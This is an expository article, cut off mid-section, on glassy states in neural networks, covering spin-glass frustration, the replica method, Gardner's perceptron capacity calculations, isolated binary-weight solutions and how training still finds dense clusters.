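# Glassy states in trained neural networks, and whether they make learned features hard to inspect

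## What would it mean for a trained network to be a glass?

A glass is a solid whose molecules have no regular arrangement. When a liquid cools slowly, its molecules usually line up into a crystal, the arrangement of lowest energy. If it cools fast, the molecules slow down before they can line up, and the material hardens while still disordered. The Physics Today article *Parisi shares Nobel Prize for breakthroughs in understanding disordered systems* contrasts a glass bottle with the gas inside it. The gas molecules keep taking on new positions and velocities, while the bottle's molecules remain disordered and far from equilibrium. Statistical mechanics cannot yet explain how they ended up in that particular configuration.

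An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. This broadly resembles cooling, so physicists and researchers who study the insides of networks have asked whether a trained network is in a glassy state, meaning that its weights are in one arbitrary arrangement among a vast number of about equally good ones. They have also asked whether this would make the network's insides hard to understand, which matters to anyone who wants to check what a network has learned other than by testing its answers.

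### Three spins on a triangle

Physicists often study disorder with spins, tiny magnets that in the simplest models point either up (+1) or down (−1). A configuration assigns a direction to every spin, and a rule gives each configuration an energy. The Nobel Committee for Physics, in its *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Physics 2021* (2021), introduced the subject with three magnets on the corners of a triangle, under the constraint that any two neighbours must point opposite ways. As an energy, that constraint reads

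E = s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₁

so that each pair contributes −1 when its spins are opposed and +1 when they are aligned. Three opposed pairs would give −3. But if the first spin points up and the second down, the third has to match one of them. There are only eight configurations to check:

| Configuration | Opposed pairs | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| ↑↑↑ | 0 | +3 |
| ↓↓↓ | 0 | +3 |
| ↑↑↓ | 2 | −1 |
| ↑↓↑ | 2 | −1 |
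| ↓↑↑ | 2 | −1 |
| ↑↓↓ | 2 | −1 |
| ↓↑↓ | 2 | −1 |
| ↓↓↑ | 2 | −1 |

Six of the eight configurations tie for lowest energy, and each of the six leaves one pair unsatisfied. Physicists call this frustration, meaning that local constraints conflict, so no configuration satisfies them all and many compromises are equally good. If the rule favored alignment instead, every pair could be satisfied at once, and only two configurations would have the lowest energy, all up and all down.

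Temperature sets how strongly the system favours low energy. At temperature T (measured in the same units as energy), the probability of a configuration is proportional to exp(−E/T). When T is very high, all eight configurations are equally likely, so the six compromises have a combined probability of 75%. This rises to 89% at T = 4 and over 99% at T = 1. As T falls to zero, the probability of the two bad configurations also falls to zero, and the six compromises remain equally likely, at one sixth each.

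The triangle is frustrated, but it isn't a glass, because it can move freely among its best configurations. Starting from ↑↑↓, single flips lead through ↑↓↓, ↑↓↑, ↓↓↑, ↓↑↑ and ↓↑↓ back to the start, and the energy stays at −1 throughout. The triangle that rewards alignment has only two best configurations, at energy −3, but any route between them by single flips passes through +1. At low temperature a climb of four units is very rare, so the system stays in one of them for a long time. Having many equally good states is therefore different from being stuck in one, but arguments about neural networks often confuse the two.

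### Spin glasses and their measurements

A spin glass combines frustration with randomness, on a large scale. The standard example is copper with a few manganese atoms scattered through it. Tahriri, Mahdikhah and colleagues (2025), in *Spin Glasses*, explain where the conflict comes from: the interaction between two magnetic atoms in such an alloy switches back and forth between favouring alignment and favouring opposition as the distance between them grows. The atoms sit at random distances, so the pairs get an irregular mixture of both. In a formula,

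H = −Σ Jᵢₖ σᵢσₖ

where the σ's are the spins and the couplings J are random numbers, some positive (alignment lowers the energy) and some negative (opposition lowers it). A square of four neighbouring spins is frustrated whenever an odd number of its four couplings is negative. The triangle, with three negative couplings, follows the same rule of parity. A large sample contains an enormous number of such loops.

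The random couplings stay fixed while the spins change. Physicists call this quenched disorder, and *Spin-glass dynamics* (2024) treats it as essential to the model. (Confusingly, "a quench" also means a sudden drop in temperature.) Below the freezing temperature, each spin stays close to a fixed direction, and those directions look random.

How would anyone tell that a spin glass has frozen? With an iron magnet one measures the total magnetisation, but in a spin glass the frozen directions cancel, so the total is about zero both above and below the freezing temperature. The usual remedy, which *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians* motivates in this way, starts from the overlap. For two configurations a and b of the same N spins,

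q = (1/N) Σ sᵢᵃ sᵢᵇ

which is 1 if they are identical, −1 if they are exactly opposite and near 0 if they are unrelated. On the triangle, ↑↑↓ and ↑↓↓ have overlap 1/3. The Edwards–Anderson parameter applies the idea to a single system over time: average each spin over a long period, square the average, then take the mean over all spins. Spins that keep flipping give zero. Spins that stay put give a value near one, whichever way they happen to point. The frustrated triangle, wandering round its ring of six configurations, scores zero.

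Physicists also compare two replicas, copies of the system that have identical couplings but evolve independently. In some spin glasses, the low-energy configurations split into groups, so the overlap between two replicas no longer has a single typical value. This is called replica symmetry breaking, and Giorgio Parisi's solution to the problem contributed to his half of the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics.

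Two further terms describe motion, and both rest on a measurement that Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, carried over from glasses to neural networks. Let the system run for a waiting time t_w after a quench, record its configuration, let it run for a further time t, and compute the mean squared change per spin:

Δ(t_w, t_w + t) = (1/N) Σ (sᵢ(t_w) − sᵢ(t_w + t))²

In equilibrium, the displacement between times t_w and t_w + t depends only on t. An aging system moves more slowly the longer it has been running, so its displacement also depends on t_w. Caging appears as a plateau in the same curve, where the displacement stops rising for a while and then rises again when the system escapes. The name comes from dense liquids, where a molecule is temporarily trapped by its neighbours. The height of the plateau gives the Edwards–Anderson parameter. For spins of ±1, the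 displacement equals 2(1 − q), where q is the overlap between the system's states at the two times, so a lower plateau means a tighter cage.

A system can slow down like a glass without being trapped behind high energy barriers. Baity-Jesi and colleagues use the p-spin spherical model as their reference, a theoretical glass in which continuous variables interact in groups of three or more. After a quench, its energy falls ever more slowly because directions that lead downhill become scarce. The system ends up among its highest and widest minima, far above the lowest ones, and the time needed to reach the bottom grows exponentially with the number of variables.

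### Two dictionaries

Baity-Jesi and colleagues compare a neural network to a glass by treating the weights as the spins and the loss as the energy. The training data fix the energy function, so the randomness of the data is the quenched disorder. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly picks a few examples at random and nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on them. Starting this process from random weights resembles a quench, in which a system at very high temperature is suddenly cooled to a low one.

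In a very small case the match is exact. Take a unit that multiplies three inputs by three weights, each +1 or −1, and adds up the results. Give it a single training example: for the input (1, 1, 1) the output should be 0. The squared error is

(w₁ + w₂ + w₃)² = 3 + 2(w₁w₂ + w₂w₃ + w₃w₁)

and the last bracket is the energy of the triangle. Six settings of the weights have loss 1 and two have loss 9. The frustration is plain arithmetic, since three odd numbers cannot add up to zero. With many examples, the coupling between two weights becomes the sum, over all examples, of the product of the two inputs they multiply. (Targets other than zero add a separate push on each weight.) Here the data really are the couplings. In a real network the weights vary continuously and the units are nonlinear, so the loss has no such simple form and the correspondence is looser.

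The analogy with temperature needs more care. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) recounts the usual justification for it. If one treats stochastic gradient descent as a smooth descent with random noise added, the weights eventually follow a Gibbs distribution, in which probability falls off exponentially with the loss, exactly as for the three spins. The strength of the noise then acts as the temperature. But a glass is by definition a system that hasn't reached its long-run distribution, so this result doesn't describe a network that is a glass. Also, unlike thermal noise in the simplest physical models, the noise in training need not be equally strong in every direction.

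The analogy also has a problem, because disordered systems get stuck for long times after a quench, while large networks routinely reach perfect accuracy on their training data. Baity-Jesi and colleagues call this a paradox and describe two explanations from the literature. Perhaps the loss landscape (the loss viewed as a height over the space of all weight settings) is very rough, but training still reaches good, wide basins without crossing barriers, or perhaps a large enough network has no bad traps. The number of weights clearly matters. An overparameterised network, one with enough weights to bring the training loss to about zero, can satisfy every example at once, so the examples no longer conflict at the bottom of the landscape. An underparameterised network has to fit some examples less well in order to fit others.

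A second way to map a network onto a glass is older and equally respectable. It treats the neurons as the spins and the connection strengths between them as the couplings. *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI*, in Quanta Magazine, describes a network of this kind that the physicist John Hopfield built in 1982, with neurons that are each on or off. He set the connections so that each pattern he wanted to store lay at the bottom of its own energy valley. The network recalls a pattern by starting from a damaged version of it and moving to states of lower energy.

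| In the physics | Weights as moving parts | Neurons as moving parts |
|---|---|---|
| Spins | Weights | On/off states of the neurons |
| Energy | Training loss | Energy of a pattern of activity |
| Quenched disorder | Training examples | Weights, fixed by the stored patterns |
| Quench or relaxation | Training from a random start | Recall from a partial cue |
| Low-energy state | A trained network | A remembered pattern |

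The weights are the moving parts in one column and are fixed in the other. In Hopfield's network, a "frozen" state is a pattern of activity that has settled, which is not evidence about whether training got stuck. Papers therefore have to specify which reading they intend. *High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure* (2026) explicitly distinguishes its approach from work that models the weights as spins and the training loss as their energy. In what follows, the weights are the moving parts unless the text says otherwise. But a person inspecting a network looks mostly at its activity, so the claim that glassy weights make a network unreadable needs a separate argument connecting the weights to the activity.

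### Three meanings of "frozen"

The word "glass" also refers to at least three different situations, and people regularly present evidence for one as if it were evidence for another.

One is isolation, a matter of geometry. A solution is isolated if no other solution can be reached without changing a finite fraction of the weights at once. The little unit above shows the flavour of it when it gets a fourth weight and a fourth input. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1) and the target 0, six of the sixteen settings have a loss of exactly zero, namely those with two weights up and two down. Yet any single flip raises the loss to 4, and getting from one solution to another means changing two of the four weights together. Time doesn't enter into this. Solutions are isolated or they aren't, whether or not anybody is training the network. (Strictly the definition is about very large networks, where "a finite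 fraction" means a huge number of weights.)

Arrest means that the weights have stopped changing, or nearly so. This alone does not make a network a glass, because weights also stop when the loss reaches zero and the gradient vanishes, or when somebody ends the run. Conversely, an aging glass is still moving. Arrest may also be temporary. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) reports glass-like aging during grokking (the sudden rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy is near perfect), but the weights later regain their mobility.

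The remaining situation is early fixing. Some random detail from the start of training, such as which neuron responds to what, may settle early and persist while other weights keep changing. It then partly shapes the landscape in which those weights train, much as spins move among couplings they cannot alter. Unlike those couplings, this disorder comes from inside the system. Physics has a parallel in the "self-induced spin glassiness" that Tahriri and colleagues mention in single crystals of neodymium, a pure element. In networks, one suspected cause is superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

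These can occur in any combination. For example, the weights may stop changing in a broad, flat region where all the solutions are connected. Or they may keep drifting for as long as training continues, while a division of labour that arose by chance in the first few minutes stays fixed.

### The claim in four steps

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a sentence being in French or a picture containing a wheel. When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, which we can treat as an arrow in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature usually corresponds to a direction in that space, and the further the activations extend along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

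Inspection means finding such features in a given trained network, describing what they respond to and what they do, and testing the description. If a direction stands for "French", it should respond to French sentences the researcher hasn't tried before, and weakening it should change the output as the description predicts. A network is hard to inspect to the extent that no description of manageable size passes such tests.

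With that, the claim that glassiness makes networks hard to inspect comes apart into four steps:

1. Many weight settings exist with nearly equal, low loss.
2. Training gets stuck among them, so that the starting point and the noise decide which one it ends in.
3. Different solutions hold different features.
4. Such features resist inspection.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. The first is almost too easy to satisfy. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, and a layer of 100 neurons can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways. These reordered copies contain the same features under different labels, so the claim needs solutions that still differ after the relabelling is undone. It isn't obvious how many of those there are.

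Training might move freely among many genuinely different solutions, as the frustrated triangle moves around its ring of states. It might also get stuck when there are only two good solutions, as in the triangle that rewards alignment. A large number of solutions is therefore no evidence of trapping, and we can infer little about that number from seeing training get stuck.

Even if both hold, two networks trained from different random starts could sit in separate valleys and still learn the same features, because the data contain wheels and French sentences whatever the starting weights were. Conversely, a continuous path of low loss might join two solutions while the features gradually change along it. Distance in weight space is a poor guide to how much the features differ, so researchers have to compare the features directly.

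A newcomer would probably accept the last step too quickly, because "arbitrary" sounds close to "unreadable".

Arbitrary features aren't necessarily hard to inspect. Which side of the road a country drives on is arbitrary, but a visitor can work it out in a minute. A network could likewise hold features that no other training run would have produced, each of them easy to understand. And even if training had only one possible solution, the resulting network could still be very hard to interpret.

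Someone inspecting a network can read every weight, run any input and alter any activation, whereas a physicist studying a copper-manganese alloy cannot measure the spin direction of every atom and has to rely on averages. The person inspecting the network also has to explain only that network, not the others that training might have produced. But a complete list of the alloy's spin directions would explain very little, even though it would be accurate. The fourth step amounts to claiming the same about a list of a trained network's features.

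## How does the replica method count the solutions of a learning problem?

Physicists can calculate how many solutions the simplest kind of network has, even though nobody can list the solutions of a large one. Elizabeth Gardner, a British physicist who worked on spin glasses, did this in 1987 and 1988 for a single layer of weights. Hopfield had set the weights of his memory network by a fixed rule, and Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, put the capacity of such a rule at about 0.14 patterns per neuron. Gardner instead considered every possible choice of weights and calculated what fraction of them would store a given set of patterns. She found that the best choice could store 2 patterns per neuron. In her calculation, the weights vary while the patterns stay fixed as the quenched disorder, as Mézard (1989) explains in *The space of interactions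 in neural networks*.

### The volume of weights that fit

A perceptron multiplies N inputs by N weights, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the sum. Give it P patterns to classify, each a list of N random numbers from a standard normal distribution, with a label of +1 or −1 that a coin toss decides. The labels have nothing to do with the patterns, so the perceptron can only memorise them. Physicists call this the storage problem. Multiplying each pattern by its own label makes every label +1 and leaves the statistics unchanged. The weights w then fit a pattern ξ if its field

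h = (1/√N) Σ wᵢ ξᵢ

is at least κ, where κ is a margin that the user chooses. At κ = 0 the sign only has to be right, and a positive κ demands that it stay right when noise disturbs the pattern a little.

Doubling all the weights changes no signs, so Gardner fixed their overall length by requiring Σ wᵢ² = N. The possible weights then form the surface of a sphere in N dimensions, and the model is called the spherical perceptron. Her central quantity, now known as the Gardner volume, is the volume of the part of the sphere that fits everything:

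Z = ∫ dw Θ(h₁ − κ) Θ(h₂ − κ) … Θ(h_P − κ)

Each factor Θ is 1 if the weights fit that pattern and 0 if they don't. In the binary perceptron, where every weight is +1 or −1, the integral becomes a sum over the 2ᴺ weight settings, and Z is the number of solutions. The capacity is the largest load α = P/N at which solutions typically exist when N is very large.

*High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks* (Malatesta, 2023) describes the solutions of a spherical perceptron geometrically. At zero margin, each pattern rules out half of the sphere, with the halves oriented at random. The remaining region is always convex, meaning that the shortest arc between two solutions passes only through other solutions. A spherical perceptron can therefore have an enormous number of solutions without any barrier between them.

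In 1965, Thomas Cover published a geometric derivation of the capacity of 2, which *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity* (2025) cites as an independent check on Gardner's answer. With two weights and four patterns, the weights lie on a circle, and the patterns' boundary lines cut it into eight arcs. Each arc gives the patterns a different set of labels, so the perceptron can fit eight of the sixteen possible sets. For any N, the fraction it can fit is one half when P = 2N, and the drop from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around that point becomes sharper as N grows. Cover's argument doesn't describe how the solutions are arranged, and it doesn't apply to binary weights.

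### Why the logarithm must be averaged

Z depends on the patterns, so it differs from one data set to the next. Its average over data sets can be badly misleading.

Suppose each new pattern leaves either a quarter or three quarters of the remaining volume, with equal probability. On average a pattern leaves half, so after 100 patterns the average volume is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A typical data set has about fifty patterns of each kind, which leaves (3/16)⁵⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻³⁷. The average is nearly two million times larger than the typical value because it is dominated by a few data sets in which unusually many patterns leave three quarters of the volume.

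In the binary perceptron, too, the average number of solutions can be far larger than the typical number. At zero margin, a given setting of the N weights fits each of the P patterns with probability 1/2, so the average number of solutions is 2ᴺ⁻ᴾ, which stays above one until P = N. But typical data sets run out of solutions at a load P/N of about 0.833 (Brice Huang, 2024, *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*). With 1,000 weights and 900 patterns, the average is 2¹⁰⁰, but a typical data set should have no solution.

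Logarithms solve this problem. They turn the product into a sum of many contributions, and sums of that kind cluster around their mean. So Gardner averaged ln Z rather than Z. The result per weight,

φ = (1/N) ⟨ln Z⟩

is the entropy of solutions, and the typical Z is roughly exp(Nφ). (The angle brackets stand for an average over data sets.) Physicists call ⟨ln Z⟩ the quenched average and ln⟨Z⟩ the annealed one. The annealed average is much easier to calculate and never smaller, so it still gives an upper bound.

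### From one copy to n copies, and then to none

The average of a logarithm is hard to compute directly. The replica method replaces it with averages of powers:

⟨ln Z⟩ = lim (⟨Zⁿ⟩ − 1)/n as n → 0

This follows from Zⁿ = exp(n ln Z), which is close to 1 + n ln Z when n is small. For example, if Z is 1 for half of the data sets and 100 for the other half, the average of ln Z is 2.303. Averaging Zⁿ over the data sets, subtracting 1 and dividing by n gives 2.356 at n = 0.01 and 2.308 at n = 0.001.

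Nobody knows how to calculate ⟨Zⁿ⟩ directly for n = 0.01. For a whole number n, though, Zⁿ counts groups of n solutions to the same data set, one for each of n replicas. Take n = 2 at zero margin, and fix two settings of the weights with overlap q. A random pattern produces two fields with correlation q, and both are positive with probability

1/4 + arcsin(q)/(2π)

which is 1/4 for unrelated settings, 1/3 at q = 1/2 and 1/2 for identical ones. Similar settings are therefore more likely to survive all P patterns together. But there are far fewer similar pairs than unrelated ones. ⟨Z²⟩ adds up, over all values of q, the number of pairs times their chance of survival.

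For n replicas there is an overlap q_ab for every pair a and b, and together these form an n × n overlap matrix. Malatesta derives the general result,

⟨Zⁿ⟩ ≈ ∫ dq exp{N [G_S(q) + α G_E(q)]}

where G_S measures how many groups of n settings have the overlaps q, and G_E is the logarithm of the probability that all n settings fit one random pattern. The patterns have dropped out of the problem. In exchange, the replicas, which started out independent, now depend on one another through q. And because N multiplies the whole exponent, the matrix with the best balance between the two terms dominates everything else when N is large.

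The method stops being rigorous at the last step, where n goes to zero. A matrix can't have a fractional number of rows, so one has to guess a pattern for its entries that gives a formula valid for any n. Even a formula that is correct at every whole number doesn't determine the slope at zero, because adding sin(πn) to it would change that slope by π without changing any of the values at whole numbers.

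### One overlap for every pair

Gardner made the simplest assumption, called replica symmetry, that every pair of different replicas has the same overlap q. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, justify it by noting that the replicas are an artificial device, so one would expect nothing to distinguish one pair from another. The number q is also the typical overlap between two solutions drawn at random from all the solutions to one data set.

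For the spherical perceptron, maximising the exponent gives a single equation,

q = α(1 − q) ∫ Dx [G(u)/H(u)]², with u = (κ + √q x)/√(1 − q)

Here ∫ Dx means averaging over a standard normal variable x, G is the normal density and H(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds u. At low load the solutions fill a large region and two of them are usually uncorrelated, so q is near 0, as *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) describes. Adding patterns shrinks the region and raises q. At capacity q reaches 1, meaning that the region has shrunk to a point. In that limit G(u)/H(u) behaves like u when u is large and positive and vanishes when u is large and negative, and the equation reduces to

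1/α_c(κ) = ∫ Dx (x + κ)², over x from −κ to ∞

At zero margin, the right-hand side is the average of x² over half of the bell curve. The whole curve would give 1, so half of it gives 1/2, and the capacity is 2 patterns per weight. A margin of 1 reduces this to about 0.52.

Mézard derived the same equations without replicas, using the cavity method. He added one pattern to a large system, then one weight, and required that the enlarged system have the same statistics as the original. This derivation is longer, but it shows what replica symmetry assumes physically, which is that the solutions form a single group where different weights are only weakly correlated, as are the fields of different patterns. The assumption is correct for the spherical perceptron at non-negative margin. Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved Gardner's formula for that case in *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem* (2003),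 so this part of the theory no longer depends on the replica method.

### When the overlaps split

If the solutions fall into separate groups, a single q can't describe them. Parisi's scheme for spin glasses replaces the uniform matrix with one that has blocks along its diagonal. Replicas in the same block share a high overlap q₁, and replicas in different blocks share a lower overlap q₀. This is one step of replica symmetry breaking. As n goes to zero, the block size m becomes a number between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that two independent draws land in different groups. Dividing every block into smaller blocks gives a second step, and repeating this forever gives infinitely many steps.

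| Form | Overlaps between configurations | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Replica symmetric | One value, q | One group |
| One step | q₁ inside a group, q₀ between groups | Separate groups |
| Infinitely many steps | A continuous range | Groups within groups at every scale |
| Frozen, one step | 1 inside a group, q₀ between groups | Each group is practically a single configuration |

The frozen form has caused some confusion about names. If there are exponentially many tiny groups, two random draws practically never land in the same one, so every measured overlap is q₀. The replica-symmetric count is then correct, even though each solution is isolated. For this reason Brice Huang describes the binary perceptron as replica symmetric, while Perkins and Xu (2021), in *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron*, describe the same model as conjecturally "frozen 1-RSB" (one-step replica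 symmetry breaking). They don't disagree about the mathematics. Because isolated solutions can also produce a single typical overlap, finding one between trained networks would not be evidence that their weights are connected.

### Binary weights

Gardner and Bernard Derrida first tried the replica-symmetric assumption on binary weights. The overlap reached 1 at a load of 4/π, about 1.27, which would normally mark the capacity. But the capacity can't exceed 1, because recording P random labels takes P bits and N binary weights hold only N bits. The calculated entropy was also negative above a load of 0.83, which would mean that the number of solutions for a typical data set is between 0 and 1, which is impossible.

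Krauth and Mézard solved this problem by introducing a temperature, with the number of misclassified patterns as the energy. Above a load of 0.83, the entropy reaches zero at some positive temperature, and both the energy and the entropy stay constant as the system cools further. They call this total freezing and note that it also happens in the random energy model, the simplest theoretical spin glass. The overlap matrix for the frozen state has q₁ = 1. The frozen system still misclassifies some patterns, so the learning problem has no solutions at these loads. The capacity is therefore the load at which the replica-symmetric entropy falls to zero, α ≈ 0.833.

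They supported the number with a separate geometric argument. The 2ᴺ binary settings are the corners of a hypercube that fits inside Gardner's sphere. Her region shrinks to a fraction 2⁻ᴺ of the sphere at a load of 0.85, and beyond that load one would expect it to miss every corner. The numerical evidence available in 1989 was mixed. Simulations of rather small systems had given a capacity of 0.75 ± 0.05, which is only marginally compatible with their number. Theory and simulation agreed much more closely at 10 patterns per weight, where only a negative margin is achievable. The theory predicted a margin of −1.508, and simulations gave −1.52 ± 0.02.

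As the load approaches capacity, the spherical solutions draw together into a point, but the binary ones are still far apart when the last of them vanish. Lucibello and Malatesta find that these binary solutions typically differ in 21.8% of their weights, an overlap of about 0.56. Two such solutions agree on every training pattern but would disagree on about 31% of new random patterns, since the disagreement rate is arccos(q)/π for overlap q. They can't be relabelled copies of each other, because a perceptron has no interchangeable neurons. The first step of the glass claim therefore holds in a strong sense in this small model, because a huge number of solutions exist and they are functionally different.

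Huang and Kabashima (2014), in *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses*, took a solution at random and calculated the number of other solutions at each distance from it. At any positive load, they found none below a certain distance, and that distance grew with the load. Since the distance is a fraction of N, typical solutions are isolated in the strict sense.

A rough estimate explains why. Flipping a fraction d of the weights shifts every field by a random amount of about 2√d. Any pattern whose field was closer to zero than that may now be misclassified, and the share of such patterns is proportional to √d. The probability that all αN patterns are still classified correctly is therefore about exp(−CαN√d) for some constant C. The number of weight settings at distance d is about exp(N d ln(1/d)). When d is small enough, √d is much larger than d ln(1/d). At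 d = 0.0001, for example, the first is 0.01 and the second is about 0.001. There are then too few nearby settings for any of them to be likely to solve the problem. Lowering the load α shrinks this zone without solutions but never removes it. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) reports that the zone also exists when weights have a few allowed values instead of two.

### A count by hand

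A small change to the rule makes all of this much easier to check. In the symmetric binary perceptron, the weights satisfy a pattern if its field lies between −κ and +κ. Take κ = 1. With normally distributed patterns the field of any fixed setting is a standard normal variable, so it satisfies a given pattern with probability p = 0.6827. The average number of solutions is

⟨Z⟩ = 2ᴺ p^(αN)

which falls to one when α = ln 2/(−ln p) = 0.6931/0.3817, or about 1.82 patterns per weight. With 100 weights and 100 patterns, ⟨Z⟩ is about 2⁴⁵, or 3 × 10¹³. That is a huge number, but only one setting in about 4 × 10¹⁶ is a solution.

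In this model, the average number of solutions is close to the number for a typical data set. If w is a solution then so is −w, so the solutions are always centred on zero. In the classic model their centre shifts from one data set to another, and data sets with unusually many solutions dominate the average. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron*, derived the exact distribution of Z/⟨Z⟩, the ratio of the true count to the average, for very large networks with patterns of ±1 entries. By their formula, at κ = 1 and one pattern per weight, the logarithm of this ratio has a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.31, so the true count is within roughly 30% of the average in about two data sets out of three.

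Perkins and Xu proved that typical solutions of this model are isolated and gave an equation for a distance within which there are no others. Solving it for κ = 1 and α = 1 gives about 1.14% of the weights:

| Weights (and patterns) | Expected solutions | Empty zone around a typical solution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2⁴⁵ | about 1 weight |
| 1,000 | 2⁴⁴⁹ | about 11 weights |
| 10,000 | 2⁴⁴⁹³ | about 114 weights |

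At 100 weights the isolation is barely visible. A solution has on average about 0.3 other solutions one flip away and about 1.2 two flips away, so at least seven in ten solutions have no immediate neighbour, but many have another solution not much further away. At 10,000 weights, by contrast, the nearest solution is more than a hundred flips away, and a randomly chosen one differs in about 5,000 weights.

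The proof starts from an easier "planted" model, in which one picks the weights first and then draws only patterns that those weights satisfy. In this model, a fairly short calculation compares the number of nearby candidates with the odds that each one also satisfies the patterns. Planting favours data sets with many solutions, in exact proportion to the number of solutions Z. If Z is usually close to its average, this bias is mild enough for the result to carry over to ordinary random data. Perkins and Xu showed that Z is close enough to its average, assuming that an explicit function has only one critical point in the relevant range, which their plots supported. Abbe and colleagues proved that assumption, so the capacity and isolation results are both theorems in the symmetric model.

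### How secure is 0.833?

Proof took much longer for the classic binary perceptron. In the late 1990s, Kim and Roche and, independently, Talagrand showed that its capacity is below 0.996, only slightly below the limit of 1 that follows from counting bits. The hypercube argument gives a much tighter bound. Normally distributed patterns have no preferred direction, so the expected number of corners in Gardner's region is 2ᴺ times the fraction of the sphere it covers. When that number is tiny, there is probably no solution. *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* completes this argument, which Krauth and Mézard had only outlined, and proves that the capacity is below 0.847.

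Ding and Sun proved a lower bound in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018), showing that at every load below Krauth and Mézard's value, solutions exist with some positive probability. Their method fixes an estimate of the centre of the solutions before averaging, so that rare data sets with unusually many solutions don't dominate the average. Xu's *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model* (2019) and later work raised the probability to near certainty by showing that the change from solvable to unsolvable is abrupt.

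Brice Huang proved the matching upper bound in 2024, but his result and Ding and Sun's each depend on a numerical condition. Huang's condition is that an explicit function of two variables is never positive. Plots suggest that this holds, but he presents the combined result as a conditional proof. Lucibello and Malatesta tell their students, without mentioning the conditions, that mathematicians rigorously proved the value in 2024. It would still be surprising if 0.833 were wrong. The evidence that solutions are isolated in the classic model is weaker. It comes from Haiping Huang and Kabashima's replica calculation, since the theorems of Perkins and Xu and of Abbe and colleagues cover only the symmetric version.

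### Separation without binary weights

Solutions can be separated from one another even without the restriction to ±1, which matters because weights in real networks vary almost continuously. One example is the spherical perceptron with a negative margin κ. With a negative κ, patterns may fall slightly on the wrong side, so each one removes a cap smaller than half of the sphere. With two weights, each pattern removes an arc shorter than a half circle. Two patterns pointing in nearly opposite directions can then leave two separate arcs of solutions, which is impossible at zero margin. In higher dimensions, the caps can also cut the solution region into disconnected pieces before the network reaches capacity, as Malatesta notes.

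The separation is milder, though. A solution that satisfies every pattern with a little to spare can move some distance in any direction, so no piece is a single isolated solution. Counting also becomes harder. Gardner's formula would give a capacity of about 13.3 patterns per weight at κ = −1, but the proofs of that formula rely on convexity, which a negative margin destroys. Physicists expect replica symmetry to break in this model near capacity, in some cases in infinitely many steps.

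### What a typical solution leaves out

All these calculations assume random labels. Lucibello and Malatesta study a variant with binary weights and a rule to learn, in which a "teacher" perceptron provides the labels and a "student" has to fit them. Below a load of about 1.245, exponentially many students fit the data without matching the teacher. Above it, a typical student that fits the data is identical to the teacher, so errors on new patterns drop suddenly to zero. With random labels, adding data eventually leaves no solution. The number of solutions therefore depends heavily on how much structure the data contain, and a count for random labels can't simply be applied to a network that has learned to recognise wheels. Networks with hidden layers need a separate calculation.

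The Gardner volume also gives every solution equal weight, but training doesn't pick solutions at random. It follows the loss from a starting point and may reach some solutions far more readily than others. In the worked example with 10,000 weights, a property that holds for all but one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the 2⁴⁴⁹³ solutions still fails for 2³⁴⁹³ of them, and a training algorithm could end up among those exceptions every time. There is some reason to suspect this. According to Perkins and Xu, Braunstein and Zecchina found solutions of the binary perceptron with a simple algorithm in 2006, even though nearly all of the perceptron's solutions appear to be isolated. One proposed explanation is that such algorithms find rare, dense clusters instead.

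## How can training find solutions when typical ones are isolated?

Binary perceptrons are much easier to train than the isolation of their typical solutions suggests. *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) lists four simple algorithms that can fit random patterns, with maximum loads between 0.69 and 0.75 patterns per weight, not far below the capacity of 0.833. Their running time grows almost linearly with problem size. One of them, SBPI, takes the patterns one at a time and makes simple local updates.

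Training's success is puzzling because a search that improves the weights step by step needs some sign that it is getting closer to a solution, and an isolated solution has no others nearby to guide the search. Huang and Kabashima attributed the difficulty of learning with binary weights to this isolation. Simulated annealing, a search method that imitates slow cooling, does fail here, since its solving time grows exponentially with the number of weights.

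*Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026) proves that typical solutions of the classic binary perceptron are isolated at every load and every margin. The earlier evidence came from a replica calculation, which isn't a proof, so it was still possible that training succeeds because solutions aren't really isolated. The paper shows that, for some fixed fraction δ, the share of solutions that have another solution within δN flips is at most about exp(−c√N), where c is a positive constant. This is because, as in the rough estimate above, even a few flips are very likely to break some pattern that the solution only just satisfies.

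### Counting a solution's neighbours

Baldassi and colleagues examined the solutions that the algorithms find. They started from an SBPI solution with 1,001 weights and 0.4 patterns per weight, and took a random walk that moved only between neighbouring solutions. The walk reached solutions that differed from the first in a finite fraction of the weights, and the number of solutions that far away grew exponentially with the number of weights. The same walk would be impossible from a typical solution, which has no neighbouring solutions.

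The usual replica calculation misses these solutions because the isolated ones vastly outnumber them. Baldassi and colleagues therefore counted neighbours. Let M(w, d) be the number of solutions that differ from a solution w in a fraction d of the weights. The local entropy is

S(d) = (1/N) ⟨ln M(w, d)⟩

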